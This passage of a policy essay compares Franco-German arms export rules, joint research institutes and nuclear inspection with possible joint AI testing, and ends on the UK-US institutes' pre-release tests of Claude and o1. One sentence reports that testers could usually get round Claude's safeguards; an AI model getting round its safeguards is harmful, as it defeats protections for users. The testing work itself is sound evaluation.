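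The same distinction applies to AI safety. Either country could leave a joint laboratory and test models on its own, but common test formats and an agreement between the two institutes to accept each other's results are useful only if both countries take part. A joint body that began with these would give its members more reason to stay than one that began with a laboratory.

Less flattering explanations fit the same facts. Research and standards are cheap, so governments can continue them without believing in them. Keeping the FCAS name was mainly a way to save face, and a slimmed-down MGCS may be another. The surviving projects had also lasted only a few months by the end of 2026, and France will elect a new president in spring 2027. They have not yet passed any durability check that involves a change of government or a serious dispute.

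The partners can leave many things open in a modular system, but somebody has to define the interface, and everyone then has to build to it. This could easily lead to a dispute, because Airbus led the work on the combat cloud and Dassault makes the French aircraft that would have to connect to it.

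## Who may sell or share what was built together

France and Germany can agree on how their aircraft will exchange data and still disagree about who may buy them. Each state licenses arms exports from its own territory, including exports of parts. A French firm that puts a German motor in its missile therefore needs a German licence as well as a French one to export the missile. Germany can refuse, even if France designed, paid for and sold the missile. France has the same power over German weapons with French parts.

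### The promise of 1972

The French and German defence ministers, Michel Debré and Helmut Schmidt, addressed exports of jointly built weapons in an agreement concluded in two steps, on 7 December 1971 and 7 February 1972, according to B2's *Les accords Debré-Schmidt sur les exportations de matériels militaires produits en commun* (2019). Under the agreement's second article, which a French deputy later quoted in a question to the government at the Assemblée nationale, neither government would stop the other from exporting weapons that the two had developed or produced together. Either could still refuse a licence for its own components, but only in exceptional cases and after consulting the other.

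In effect, each state consented in advance to sales it did not yet know about. For decades this suited both. France sold the Milan missile around the world without having to persuade Bonn to accept each customer, and German firms earned money from sales that their own government might have found awkward to license. *Waffen aus Deutschland?* (Gray, 2016), a history of West German arms exports, describes how Schmidt, once among the arms lobby's loudest critics, came to see exports as a way to court foreign governments and create jobs. Opponents in his own party limited how far he could go.

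The promise had two weaknesses. Each government decided for itself what counted as exceptional, and no court or arbitrator could overrule it. The agreement also covered joint weapons, while many French products just contained German parts, and a vehicle that a French firm designs alone and fits with a German gearbox is hardly a joint development.

Germany blocked exports of French vehicles in 2012 and 2014, according to GRIP (2021), a Belgian peace research institute. A deputy complained that the 1972 agreement should have ruled out such refusals, and that Germany's strict policy towards most buyers outside the EU and NATO was hurting French firms. GRIP attributes the dispute to the two governments reading the same rules differently, including the EU's common criteria for arms exports.

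### The Saudi freeze

In October 2018, after the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia. The war in Yemen was another reason, according to AFP's *Germany under fire for Saudi arms export ban* (2019). Germany accounted for only about 1.8% of arms sales to the kingdom, according to TRT World. But German firms also made parts for other countries' weapons, so the freeze affected much more than Germany's own sales.

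Britain hoped to sell Saudi Arabia 48 more Typhoons for about £10 billion, and the 72 it had already delivered needed spare parts, some of them German. The freeze also stopped the Meteor, a long-range air-to-air missile carried by the Typhoon. The Saudi order was worth a reported $1.1 billion, and the missile's propulsion comes from Bayern-Chemie, a subsidiary of MBDA's German arm, according to Jane's.

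Jeremy Hunt, the British foreign secretary, wrote to Berlin asking it to exempt the Typhoon and the older Tornado immediately from its embargo on arms exports to Saudi Arabia. DW's *Germany rebuffs UK over Saudi arms exports* reported his warning that Germany risked its credibility as a partner. Germany renewed the embargo in spring 2019 with some relief for existing contracts. It still banned new contracts and slowed the delivery of parts, according to Second Line of Defense's *Germany’s Embargo on Saudi Arabia and the Limits of European Arms Cooperation* (2019).

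The French government objected loudly. Bruno Le Maire, the finance minister, argued that it was pointless to make weapons together if the two countries could not export them. The French ambassador warned that the joint tank, drones and jets were at risk. Tom Enders, the head of Airbus, said that firms might have to develop "German-free" product lines, according to DW. Some firms, including Airbus, were already removing German components from some of their products, according to aviationnews.eu. Separate product lines bring back the duplication that cooperation was meant to avoid.

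BAKS (2019), Germany's federal academy for security policy, published the French economic case for arms exports. According to that case, French shipyards would have closed years ago without customers outside Europe, and a country that gave up exports would permanently have to spend at least 4% of its national income on defence, instead of 1.5% or 2%. The 4% looks more like a debating figure than an estimate, and it is somewhat less persuasive now that NATO's members have agreed, in 2025, to aim for 3.5% on core defence.

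Germany had a case too, since a government that forbids a sale at home but lets the same parts reach the same buyer through France has not really forbidden it. The German coalition was divided. The Social Democrats wanted to keep the freeze, partly because many German voters distrust arms sales, while Merkel's conservatives wanted to repair relations with Paris and London. The 1972 agreement had spared German politicians this argument by leaving the decision to France, but by 2019 many of them no longer wanted to leave it there.

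### The 2019 agreement

In the Treaty of Aachen, the two states promised to "develop a common approach on arms exports with regard to joint projects". Within weeks, the far-right deputy Louis Aliot asked in *Défendons les emplois en matière de Défense !* whether Macron and Merkel had already made a secret deal on 14 January 2019. The French government denied having signed or considered one. The industry wanted something public, and that April Éric Trappier, speaking for the French aerospace association GIFAS, called for a revision of the 1972 text with the joint fighter in mind, according to *Reworking the Franco-German Arms Export Policies* (Tran, 2019).

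Macron announced the new agreement after meeting Merkel in Toulouse on 16 October 2019. Spain joined a three-way version in 2021. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (2025) published the treaty text in English in September 2025 as the *Agreement on Defence Export Controls*. The wider agreement keeps the bilateral deal's three categories and 20% threshold, and its annexes explain how they work.

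Article 1 covers programmes run by governments, such as a joint fighter jet. A state that wants to sell must tell its partners well before formal negotiations begin. They may object only if the sale would harm their "direct interests" or national security, and they have at most two months to do so. If a partner objects, the governments hold high-level talks, and that partner must try hard to propose an alternative.

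Article 2 applies similar rules to projects that companies start themselves, but only after all the governments concerned recognise that the project helps to integrate their defence industries. It does not explicitly require an objecting state to suggest an alternative.

**Article 3** sets the de minimis threshold for products that merely include a partner's parts. If those parts make up less than 20% of the final system's value, the partner must license them without delay, though it can refuse in order to protect its direct interests or national security. The threshold does not apply to a long list of goods, including guns, ammunition, missiles, tank turrets and engines for crewed military aircraft.

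The remaining articles set up a permanent body to settle practical differences, apply existing security agreements to classified information, and let any state leave with six months' notice. A state that leaves must still honour the agreement for licences that firms requested before its departure took effect.

Suppose a French company sells an armoured vehicle for €5 million, plus €1 million for training and spare parts. It buys the engine and gearbox from Germany for €700,000. It also buys electronics for €400,000 from a French supplier, whose own German components cost €200,000. The French company must count these too, because that supplier provides more than 2% of the vehicle's value. The German share is then:

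(700,000 + 200,000) ÷ 5,000,000 = 18%

Germany should license the parts without delay. If the company adds German sights for €150,000, the German share rises to 21% and the ordinary licensing rules apply. The share would be 17.5% if the total included the €1 million for training and spares, but the agreement excludes it. The company could return to 18% by using French sights instead, so the threshold gives firms a reason to go partly "German-free". A German cannon would need an ordinary licence whatever its price.

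Early reports oversimplified the deal. Military Periscope's *Deal Reached With Berlin On Arms Exports* (2019), drawing on dpa, reported that Germany could veto a sale if German parts exceeded 20%. That is roughly true of purchased parts, but joint government programmes have no threshold. Shephard Media's *France, Germany break impasse on arms exports* reported French officials' claim that the deal removed the risk of either country halting a joint export, but a partner can still do so by invoking its direct interests, which it judges for itself. The deal's text also does not state outright that a partner who misses the two-month deadline has consented.

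Finabel's *Towards a common EU arms export policy* compares the 2019 deal with the 1972 agreement, and the two are very similar. The 2019 deal mainly adds the deadline and the rule for products that are not joint. Neither agreement settles which buyers are acceptable, which is why GRIP concluded that the 2019 text had produced no common approach to sales outside Europe.

### Exports since 2019

Governments keep most licensing decisions confidential, so it is hard to know how often the agreement has prevented a refusal, but its membership has grown. In 2020 the German government was not negotiating similar terms with Britain, Spain or Italy (Bundesregierung, *Europäische Rüstungskooperation*, 2020), but Spain signed the agreement the following year.

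Germany's best-known changes of policy came from politics, not the treaty. In January 2024 the foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, dropped Berlin's objection to more Typhoons for Saudi Arabia, citing Saudi help in shooting down Houthi missiles fired at Israel. In July 2025 Merz's government cleared the aircraft for Turkey, and that October Britain signed a contract to sell 20 of them. France does not build the Typhoon, so the 2019 agreement did not affect either decision. In August 2025 Merz suspended licences for weapons that Israel could use in Gaza, and he lifted the suspension in November. A partner planning a twenty-year programme could not have predicted any of these changes.

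The agreement's main purpose was to reassure France about the joint fighter and tank. Neither has produced anything to sell, so Article 1 has never been tested in the case its drafters had in mind. On 1 December 2025 the Franco-German Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of both parliaments, adopted a resolution on making joint arms projects succeed, published as the Bundestag's *Beschluss der Deutsch-Französischen Parlamentarischen Versammlung vom 1. Dezember 2025 zu gemeinsamen Rüstungsprojekten* (2026). Six months later the fighter project had ended.

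### Two satellites and an American rocket

A partnership may also need consent from outside. In June 1967 France and West Germany merged their separate plans for communications satellites into one programme, Symphonie, with equal shares of cost and work. Officials repeatedly had to move contracts between French and West German firms to keep the shares equal, which caused delays, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970). In three years the budget rose from $40 million to almost $130 million, and the first launch slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973.

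The partners also had no rocket. Europe's launcher, Europa II, was still in development, and the United States had reasons to be careful about offering one. The United States was the leading member of Intelsat, an international consortium founded in 1964 to run a single global satellite system, and a European regional system might have taken some of Intelsat's traffic. In October 1968 NASA offered to launch Symphonie for a fee, provided both sides could agree on the satellite's experimental character.

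American documents from that autumn show the purpose of the condition. *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a memo from the White House's Office of Telecommunications Management, pointed out that no nation could set up a regional system without launch services, and called this the one area where the United States could protect its commitments to Intelsat. It advised against launching any communications satellite whose use would conflict with Intelsat's objectives. In an attached telegram, the American embassy in Paris reported that a French official regretted the narrow definition of "experimental", which apparently excluded regular government traffic. The Americans had some reason for suspicion. According to the CIA, the two governments called Symphonie purely experimental at first, but within months let it be known unofficially that they saw it as the start of an operational system.

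Europa II failed on its launch in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. The Soviet Union said it could not launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites before 1976, which left the United States. *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites* (University of North Texas Libraries, 1974) records the notes the United States exchanged with France and Germany on 21 and 24 June 1974. The satellites launched from Cape Canaveral in December 1974 and August 1975.

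Under the diplomatic terms, France and Germany confirmed that Symphonie was experimental and promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if it ever went into regular operation. Popular accounts describe the condition a little more strictly, as a ban on commercial use. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, for example, reports that the NASA contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian purposes. The result was much the same as a ban, since Symphonie never competed with Intelsat.

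European governments approved Ariane, the rocket that later won much of the commercial launch market, in July 1973. That was almost a year before the exchange of notes, so the final terms cannot have caused the decision, but the preceding years of uncertainty probably contributed to it. In 1971 Rogers reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* that the Europeans would give up their own launcher to join the American space programme only if Washington promised to launch their regional satellites. André Lebeau, who later headed the French space agency, argued that Ariane would never have won approval if the Americans had sold the two Symphonie launches without conditions.

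The strongest version of the story comes from Lebeau, a French space official. France wanted a launcher for independence in any case, and Germany and Britain agreed partly because the same package funded projects they preferred, a laboratory for the Space Shuttle and a maritime satellite. The American condition strengthened a French argument that already had other support.

### Why a small part can stop a large sale

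The suppliers of the Meteor's motor and Symphonie's rocket had power over the partners because the partners could not replace either in time. Both are cases of hold-up, and the price of the part hardly mattered. Using that power also weakens it, because each refusal gives the partners a reason to pay for a substitute. The United States kept Symphonie out of the commercial market and, within a decade, faced a European competitor in launching satellites.

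Governments have tried several rules to limit this power:

| Rule | What it prevents | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Consent in advance (1972) | An argument over every customer | Each state decides what counts as an exception |
| Value threshold (2019) | A veto through minor parts | Leaves out the most sensitive weapons |
| Two-month deadline (2019) | Blocking a sale by never answering | A prompt refusal still stops the sale |
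| Terms agreed with the outside supplier (1974) | A refusal just before launch | The supplier largely sets the terms |

A joint AI testing body would need outsiders' consent too, as Britain's trouble with American models suggests, and either partner could also veto sharing its results. If a German contract gave the body access to a model and French staff wrote the tests, either government could claim a say before the findings went to a third country. A value threshold would not help, because a test result has no price. A list of exceptions might help if the partners agreed in advance to share everything with named allies except, for example, working instructions for an attack. The deadline would have to be much shorter than in the arms agreement, because a developer can release a model long before two months are up.

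## Joint institutes that have lasted

The French and German defence ministries have run the French-German Research Institute of Saint-Louis (ISL) together since 1959. It works on guns, ammunition, explosives and armour, much the same subjects that have divided the two countries in three attempts at a common tank. Its work stops before there is a weapon to sell, which is the stage at which France and Germany quarrel over exports.

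Two other joint bodies have lasted for decades. The Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL), which France and Germany founded and Britain later joined, runs a research reactor in Grenoble. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants through ABACC. The three do such different work that any feature they share deserves attention.

### A weapons laboratory with two directors

ISL grew out of the French search for German scientists in 1945. Hubert Schardin directed a research institute of the German air force's technical academy, which had moved from Berlin to Biberach, in southern Germany. In late May, France invited him to settle in Saint-Louis with the institute's scientists, according to ISL's *First beginnings after the 2nd World War*. The arrangement looked temporary, but the work was good and the laboratory grew. It also helped that Saint-Louis is in Alsace, only 4 km from Germany, so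 the scientists could work in France and live in Germany, as described in CORDIS's *France and Germany in the ERA driving seat*.

When West Germany created its armed forces in the mid-1950s, some of the country's best defence scientists were working only for France. Schardin and Cassagnou, the French engineer who headed the laboratory, proposed that the two countries continue the research together. The governments signed an agreement on 31 March 1958, and the institute started work on 22 June 1959. It has legal personality, so it can sign contracts in its own name.

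The laboratory already had a site and a team, so the founders avoided one argument that economists would expect, over where to build it. Germany also had an unusually good reason to join, because it gained a share in the work of scientists it would otherwise have had to lure home.

ISL has one French and one German director, and the two states fund it equally. It has its own site, unlike the DFKI-Inria centre, whose offices are on the partners' premises. The two defence ministries set its objectives through their procurement agencies, according to ISL's *Binational Research Institute for Defence Technologies and Security*. Two equal directors could block each other, as two equal states can. The arrangement probably works because the ministries decide what the institute studies, which leaves the directors mainly with management.

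The stage at which ISL's work ends matters more. Engineers rate a technology's maturity from 1, a basic principle, to 9, a system in regular use. ISL covers levels 1 to 6, according to Aix-Marseille University's *Institut Franco-Allemand de Recherche de Saint Louis (ISL)*. Level 6 is a prototype that a company could later develop into equipment. Up to that point, nobody has to choose a factory or decide which army's tank a gun must fit. Future gun systems are still among ISL's five research themes, although French and German firms spent years disagreeing about the calibre of the joint tank's gun.

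This is about the closest the Franco-German record comes to a controlled comparison. The same two governments worked on similar technology in the same decades. Their joint tank projects of 1957 and 1977 failed, but the laboratory stayed open, and it also outlasted the fighter split of 1985 and the end of the joint fighter in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because the stakes were different. A few hundred researchers cost far less than a tank fleet, and ministers who had fallen out over a tank had nothing to gain by punishing the laboratory.

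Survival also does not prove that the research was worth the money. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Zum Stand deutsch-französischer Forschungskooperationen* (2026) records that when deputies asked in 2026 about research cooperation with France, the German government put the defence ministry's projects in a restricted annex. Outsiders can confirm that ISL is open and hiring, but they cannot check from that answer what Germany pays.

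ISL shows mild signs of pressure. It had 460 staff within ten years of its foundation and around 400 when CORDIS described it, a fall of about 13%. It has also widened its work to civil security and counter-terrorism, according to ISL's *Leading-edge research in defence and security in the heart of Europe*. ISL (2026) advertised a post in June 2026 in its business development office, which looks for markets, negotiates contracts and manages patents. It also mentioned the growing importance of civilian uses. The search for customers may mean that ISL wants more public money than it receives, though ministries often like to see research put to use as well. Patents could revive the arguments over money that basic research avoids, because the partners would have to divide the income.

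### A reactor that governments renew every decade

On 19 January 1967 France and Germany signed a convention to build a reactor that would produce very intense neutron beams. Neutrons pass deep into a material and scatter off its atoms, so scientists can use them to work out where the atoms are and how they move. The Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL) has run the reactor since 1972 (ILL, 2021). Britain joined in 1973 and signed an agreement on its accession in July 1974. ILL is therefore no longer binational, but it is a useful example of two governments admitting a third partner.

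The *Sixth Protocol to the Convention of 19 January 1967* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2022), which the three governments signed in September 2021, sets out the current rules. ILL is legally a company under French civil law. Its shareholders are two French research bodies, the German research centre at Jülich and the British research funder UKRI. The governments pay their shareholders annual grants to cover ILL's costs, 34% from France and 33% each from Germany and Britain.

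France pays the extra percentage point because it is the host. ILL's budget for 2024 to 2033 is about €1 billion, or €100 million a year, so the point comes to roughly €1 million a year. Hosts elsewhere pay much more. In 2026 Germany's share of FAIR, a particle accelerator in Darmstadt, is 70%, and its share of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, is 57%. France pays about 3% of each, according to the Deutscher Bundestag document.

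Several rules limit the host's influence. The German or British shareholder nominates the director. French, German and English are all working languages. The institute writes its own purchasing rules, which must treat bidders equally, so neither French nor German suppliers have a reserved share. France must also give foreign staff's children free access to public schools that prepare them to return to their own education systems. An AI institute recruiting German testers to Paris, or French ones to Berlin, would also have to consider their children's schooling.

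The three governments kept tight control over money. The steering committee and the shareholders must agree unanimously on the costs each year, and governments must approve every appointment to the committee. In theory, any partner could hold up the budget every year to extract a concession. A medium-term financial plan leaves less room for this, because the partners have already discussed most of the figures they settle each year.

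Scientists apply for time on ILL's instruments. Panels of outside experts rank the proposals on merit, and ILL also considers the balance between the countries that fund it. This is a form of juste retour, but it wastes much less than dividing factory work does. Suppose that merit alone would give French scientists 44 of every 100 days and German and British scientists 28 each. If ILL applied the funding shares strictly, it would take ten days from the lowest-ranked French experiments and give them to the next-best German and British ones. Only proposals near the cut-off would change places, and those would be close in quality. A joint AI body could divide scarce computing time in the same way.

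Smaller countries can pay for access without becoming shareholders. In 2020, eleven of them contributed about 15% of the ILL's budget, while France, Germany and Britain provided two-thirds, according to Research Professional News' *Research facility to receive €1 billion for 2024-33*. By July 2026 there were ten such countries. One is Italy, whose research council manages an agreement that secures the involvement of Italian scientists, according to Cnr's *ILL green light to extend operations until 2033* (2025). A two-state institution could also offer associate membership, which has the advantage that a small member can leave without endangering the institute.

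ILL's convention has always had a time limit. Since Britain joined, the governments have amended the clause on its duration in 1981, 1993, 2002, 2013 and 2021. In 1993, the three governments extended the convention while ILL had no working reactor. ILL had shut the reactor down in 1991 after finding cracks inside its vessel, and had to replace the vessel before restarting in 1995. The extension is good evidence of commitment, but the governments also had a strong practical reason for it, since the laboratories and instruments around the reactor would have been useless without a working reactor.

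The joint fighter also depended on periodic renewal, but its renewals brought much higher costs and new disputes over control. With each new ILL protocol, the governments agree to keep paying for an institute that already works, under rules that change little. A time limit is therefore less dangerous for an institute with steady costs than for a programme whose costs keep growing.

The 2021 protocol also provided for the reactor to shut down permanently at the end of 2030 unless the governments agreed by the end of 2027 to keep it running until 2033. They agreed in May 2025, more than two years before the deadline. UKRI's *Green light to extend ILL operations until 2033* called the timing crucial because preparations are lengthy and complex, and ILL (2025) announced that it could now plan its science until the end of 2033. Under the protocol, the reactor will then shut down permanently.

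A closing date does not mean the partnership failed. In 2019 France shut its national neutron source, Orphée, and Germany shut one in Berlin, while the joint reactor kept running. The governments described it in the protocol as having the highest neutron flux in the world, so none of them had an equal substitute at home. This fits the weapons record, where states left joint projects most easily when they could get something acceptable alone.

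Leaving ILL is also expensive. The protocol contains no procedure for withdrawal before the end of 2033. After that, a government must give three years' notice, and it still owes its share of the cost of dismantling the reactor and dealing with the radioactive waste. An AI testing institute would have no such costs, so its founders would have to create an exit cost deliberately, for example by making a departing state pay salaries through a long notice period.

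### Two rivals that inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil had more reason to distrust each other than France and Germany have today. Brazil began a covert nuclear weapons programme in 1975 and abandoned it in the late 1980s, and Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The machines that do this can make reactor fuel or, if run for longer, bomb material.

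The two governments moved towards inspection in stages. They reaffirmed their nuclear dialogue in a joint declaration in November 1988, according to a chronology by Nuclear Engineering International. In November 1990 they created a common system for accounting for nuclear material and announced that they would begin inspecting each other. In July 1991 they signed the agreement that established ABACC in Guadalajara, Mexico.

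The joint agency, ABACC, was a late addition. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*, a participant recalls that the plan during the 1990 talks was for Brazil's and Argentina's nuclear energy commissions to inspect each other's countries. Joint ownership probably makes bad news easier to handle. If Brazil's commission had reported missing uranium in Argentina, one government would have been accusing the other, whereas ABACC can report the same finding on behalf of both.

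The inspectors mostly keep their jobs at home and work for ABACC during missions, so the agency needs only a small permanent staff. Its two top posts alternate between the countries. According to Dias (2024), the inspectors check how much nuclear material a plant holds, along with the operator's accounts and measuring equipment. They also use seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits. How often they visit depends on the type of plant, the type and quantity of material, and how quickly someone could convert it for a weapon.

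The basic calculation compares the material a plant should hold, given what has gone in and out, with what inspectors measure. A plant that starts the year with 200 kg of uranium, receives 80 kg and ships 75 kg should hold 205 kg. If the inspectors measure 204.6 kg, 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. That gap may mean nothing if the measurements are accurate only to within 0.6 kg, but the operator needs to explain it if they are accurate to within 0.1 kg. A useful finding therefore includes both the missing amount and the margin of error.

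ABACC completed its whole inspection plan in 2020, during the pandemic. It is still active, and in late October 2026 it trained ten new Argentine inspectors in Buenos Aires.

In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil and ABACC signed a four-party agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Under the agreement (Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991), the IAEA makes its own measurements but must avoid needlessly repeating ABACC's work, and each party normally pays its own costs. Most disputes that the parties cannot settle go to five arbitrators, whose decision is binding. According to NTI, a non-proliferation organisation, the IAEA would refer a violation by either country to the UN Security Council.

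The four-party agreement originally lasted only as long as the two countries' bilateral agreement, so they could have ended the IAEA's inspections under it by ending the bilateral agreement. An exchange of letters in 1999, reproduced in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/435/Mod.3*, made the exit terms stricter for Brazil. The inspections now continue as long as Brazil belongs to any one of three treaties: the bilateral agreement, the regional treaty against nuclear weapons in Latin America, or the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

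Argentina and Brazil also benefit from keeping the arrangement. Since June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export controls, has accepted the four-party agreement as politically equivalent to the IAEA's stricter inspection protocol, according to Cyber Policy Portal. Neither country has signed that protocol. If either dismantled ABACC, it would presumably face new pressure to sign or find it harder to buy sensitive technology.

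### The hidden centrifuges at Resende

Brazil challenged the inspection system in 2004 at its new enrichment plant in Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, where IAEA inspectors found parts of the equipment covered. Brazil claimed that its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, were up to 30% more efficient than earlier ones, and that competitors could steal the design if the inspectors saw it. It offered to let the inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant instead.

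The IAEA wanted a better view to be sure that nobody was diverting uranium. Secrecy at an enrichment plant also looked bad while the world was learning about the illicit trade in centrifuge designs. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes persistent rumours that Brazil had obtained foreign technology covertly. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, Brazil was more likely hiding where the centrifuges came from than protecting an invention. The dispute was difficult because a government would have put up the same panels whether it had an honest trade secret or something to hide.

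The dispute over access took about seven months to settle. In April the inspectors could not see many of the machines' components. On 19 October they saw the pipes and valves, but the rest stayed behind panels. They returned on 16 November to check information about the next steps, and on 25 November the IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that ElBaradei thought the arrangement would allow credible inspections and protect Brazil's commercial secrets. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

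The compromise made technical sense because an inspector who measures the uranium going in and coming out does not need to see how a centrifuge spins, but does need to know that no extra pipe lets uranium leave unmeasured. The four-party agreement already protected such secrets by allowing a country to request a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive step and to show sensitive designs on its own premises instead of handing over copies.

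AI testers and developers have a similar argument over model weights. A developer could keep the weights hidden if the testers could see enough of the surrounding system to be sure they were testing the version to be released. The comparison fails in one important way, because the uranium that goes into a plant must either come out or stay there, and no such law applies to a model's abilities. Testers can count every question and answer without learning what the model would have done with a question nobody asked.

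The dispute was between Brazil and the IAEA, so it is weak evidence of how ABACC would handle a serious quarrel between its two members. The nuclear-powered submarine that Brazil is building may be a harder test. The four-party agreement lets a country take submarine fuel out of the normal inspection procedures while it is used for propulsion. The country must arrange this with the IAEA but does not have to reveal classified information about the submarine. Argentina would then have to accept that its inspectors cannot follow some Brazilian uranium in the usual way.

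### What the three share

The institutes differ on nearly every point that a treaty lawyer would check:

| | ISL | ILL | ABACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Franco-German treaty, 1958 | Convention of 1967 and a company under French law | Bilateral agreement of 1991 and a four-party agreement with the IAEA |
| Money | Equal halves | 34% France, 33% Germany, 33% Britain, plus smaller members' payments | Equal halves, while the IAEA pays its own costs |
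| Staffing | One director from each country | German or British shareholder nominates the director | Top posts alternate, and inspectors check the other country |
| Output | Research, up to prototypes | Experiments by visiting scientists | Inspection findings |
| Cost of leaving | Loss of a laboratory on French soil, for Germany | Three years' notice and a share of the dismantling bill | For Brazil, IAEA inspections continue under other treaties |
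| Outside support | Little | Ten smaller member countries | IAEA and Nuclear Suppliers Group |

Outside support helps but is evidently not essential, since ISL has the least of it and is the oldest of the three. A large permanent staff is not essential either. Debre and Dijkstra's link between staff size and survival fits ISL and ILL, which employ hundreds of people, but ABACC relies on borrowed inspectors. ILL has lasted under a convention that has repeatedly needed renewal, while ISL still works under its original treaty.

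All three institutes settled at the start how the partners would share in running them. They paired directors, alternated posts or let the non-host partner nominate the director. Each arrangement lets a minister tell parliament that the other side is not in charge. The fighter's partners also agreed on a leader, but they never settled how much authority that leader had.

None of the three institutes makes a product that its owners sell in competition with each other. Their results are mostly useful to every partner at once, as the economics of shared findings would predict. ISL's patents are a partial exception, and time on ILL's instruments is scarce, but neither gives one country's industry a product that the other country's industry loses.

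These institutes have also rarely had to report bad news about the governments that own them. ABACC is the only one whose job is to judge its owners, and it has never had to report Brazil or Argentina for diverting nuclear material. Most of its findings confirm that the material is accounted for. An AI testing body would find worrying behaviour in some models almost every time it looked, sometimes in those of a French or German company. ABACC's thirty-five years of clean inspections are good evidence that two states can run routine inspections together, but much weaker evidence that their institution would survive a finding that embarrassed one of them.

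### Laboratories that shrank or lost a partner

A few hand-picked survivors are weak evidence of what makes an institute last, because institutes that closed may have had the same habits. The German government's answer to deputies in July 2026 offers a less selective starting point. The deputies had asked for the largest research cooperations with France, and the public part of the answer lists 24, chosen by their funding for the year. Only three are purely Franco-German: a battery research project that ends in 2027; the Centre Marc Bloch, a research centre in Berlin; and AWIPEV, an Arctic research base on Svalbard that the two countries fund equally.

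Standing institutes with exactly two owners are therefore rare, even between two governments that cooperate widely. The reason is not clear from the list. Such institutes may tend to fail, or governments may seldom found them because a third partner reduces what each one pays. The list also omits ISL and the defence ministry's other work. Deputies could not learn which cooperations were worth the money, because the government replied that looking at individual projects cannot establish their overall benefit to the economy.

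At least one successful joint laboratory lost a partner. From the 1970s the German Max Planck Society and CNRS, the French national research organisation, ran a laboratory for very strong magnetic fields in Grenoble. In 1980 the German physicist Klaus von Klitzing discovered the quantum Hall effect there, for which he won the Nobel Prize in 1985. The Max Planck Society still left in the mid-2000s. CNRS kept the magnets running and later combined the laboratory with one in Toulouse.

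The German partner left despite the institute's excellent science, so a joint AI institute could not rely on good test results to secure its future. With only two members, one exit ended the partnership, but the host carried on with the building, the equipment and presumably much of the knowledge. The partner without the site had more to lose, so a state has reason to worry about where a joint institute will be and what it could take with it if it left.

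AWIPEV, by contrast, began as separate French and German stations at Ny-Ålesund, on Svalbard. The two countries' polar institutes merged them into one base in 2003. The existing national bodies did not prevent a joint one, although two Arctic stations a short walk apart had an obvious reason to share facilities and equipment.

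## Britain's AI testing partnerships and access to American models

ISL, ILL and ABACC work on things their owners control, such as a reactor or a stock of uranium. An institute that tests frontier AI needs models owned by private companies, most of which are American. Britain opened the first such government institute, and since 2024 it has made several testing agreements with other governments. None of these agreements created a joint body, so they are the closest precedents for the clause on INESIA and DE-AISI that France and Germany agreed at Brühl.

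### The memorandum and two joint tests

Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, when their AI safety institutes were about five months old. Such a memorandum records what governments mean to do and usually has no legal force. According to the UK government's summary of the text, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluating models, do technical research together, explore staff exchanges, share information and jointly test at least one publicly accessible model. The partnership was to start immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Two weeks later Donelan told MPs that the institutes were already aligning their methods, according to UK Parliament's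 *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024).

The institutes could share information only as far as national laws and contracts allowed. The contractual limits mattered most for testing, because a company that gives one institute access to a model can forbid that institute from sharing anything with the other.

By the end of 2024 the institutes had gone further than the memorandum required, testing two models before release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They could do so because both companies had signed agreements with the American institute that August. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* describes these agreements as voluntary arrangements for limited safety testing.

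Although the tests were called joint, each institute ran its own and gave the findings to the developer before the launch. The two then published their findings in a shared report, in November for Claude and in December for o1. Both reports covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the one on Claude also covered safeguards. For hacking, the Americans used 40 public competition problems. The British used 47 problems, most of them unpublished, and sorted them by the skill a person would need to solve them. The table compares each model with the best older model that the same institute tested.

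| Hacking tests | US institute, all 40 problems | UK institute, "apprentice" level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5% solved, best older model 35% | 36% solved, best older model 29% |
| o1 | 45% solved, best older model 35% | 36% solved, best older model 46% |

The two institutes disagreed about both models. In the American tests, Claude scored slightly below the best older model and o1 scored above it, while in the British tests Claude scored above it and o1 below. Chance explains some of this, since on a set of 40 problems, solving one more raises a score from 32.5% to 35%. The rest probably comes from the institutes using different problems and running the models differently. A binational institute that published a single grade would have had to choose between the two sets of results.

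The reports called their findings preliminary. The testers had little time, looked at only a few kinds of risk, and did not try to judge whether either model was safe overall. They could usually get round the safeguards built into Claude, but the test did not measure a company's other protections, such as monitoring its users.

### New names and new mandates

The United States renamed its institute CAISI in June 2025, four months after Britain renamed its own. Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, also gave CAISI the job of protecting American companies from what he considered burdensome foreign regulation. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes CAISI's mandate as reoriented around national security. Both institutes have moved in that direction, but this did not make it easier to share results, because each now concentrates on the findings that its own intelligence services are most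 likely to want to keep secret.

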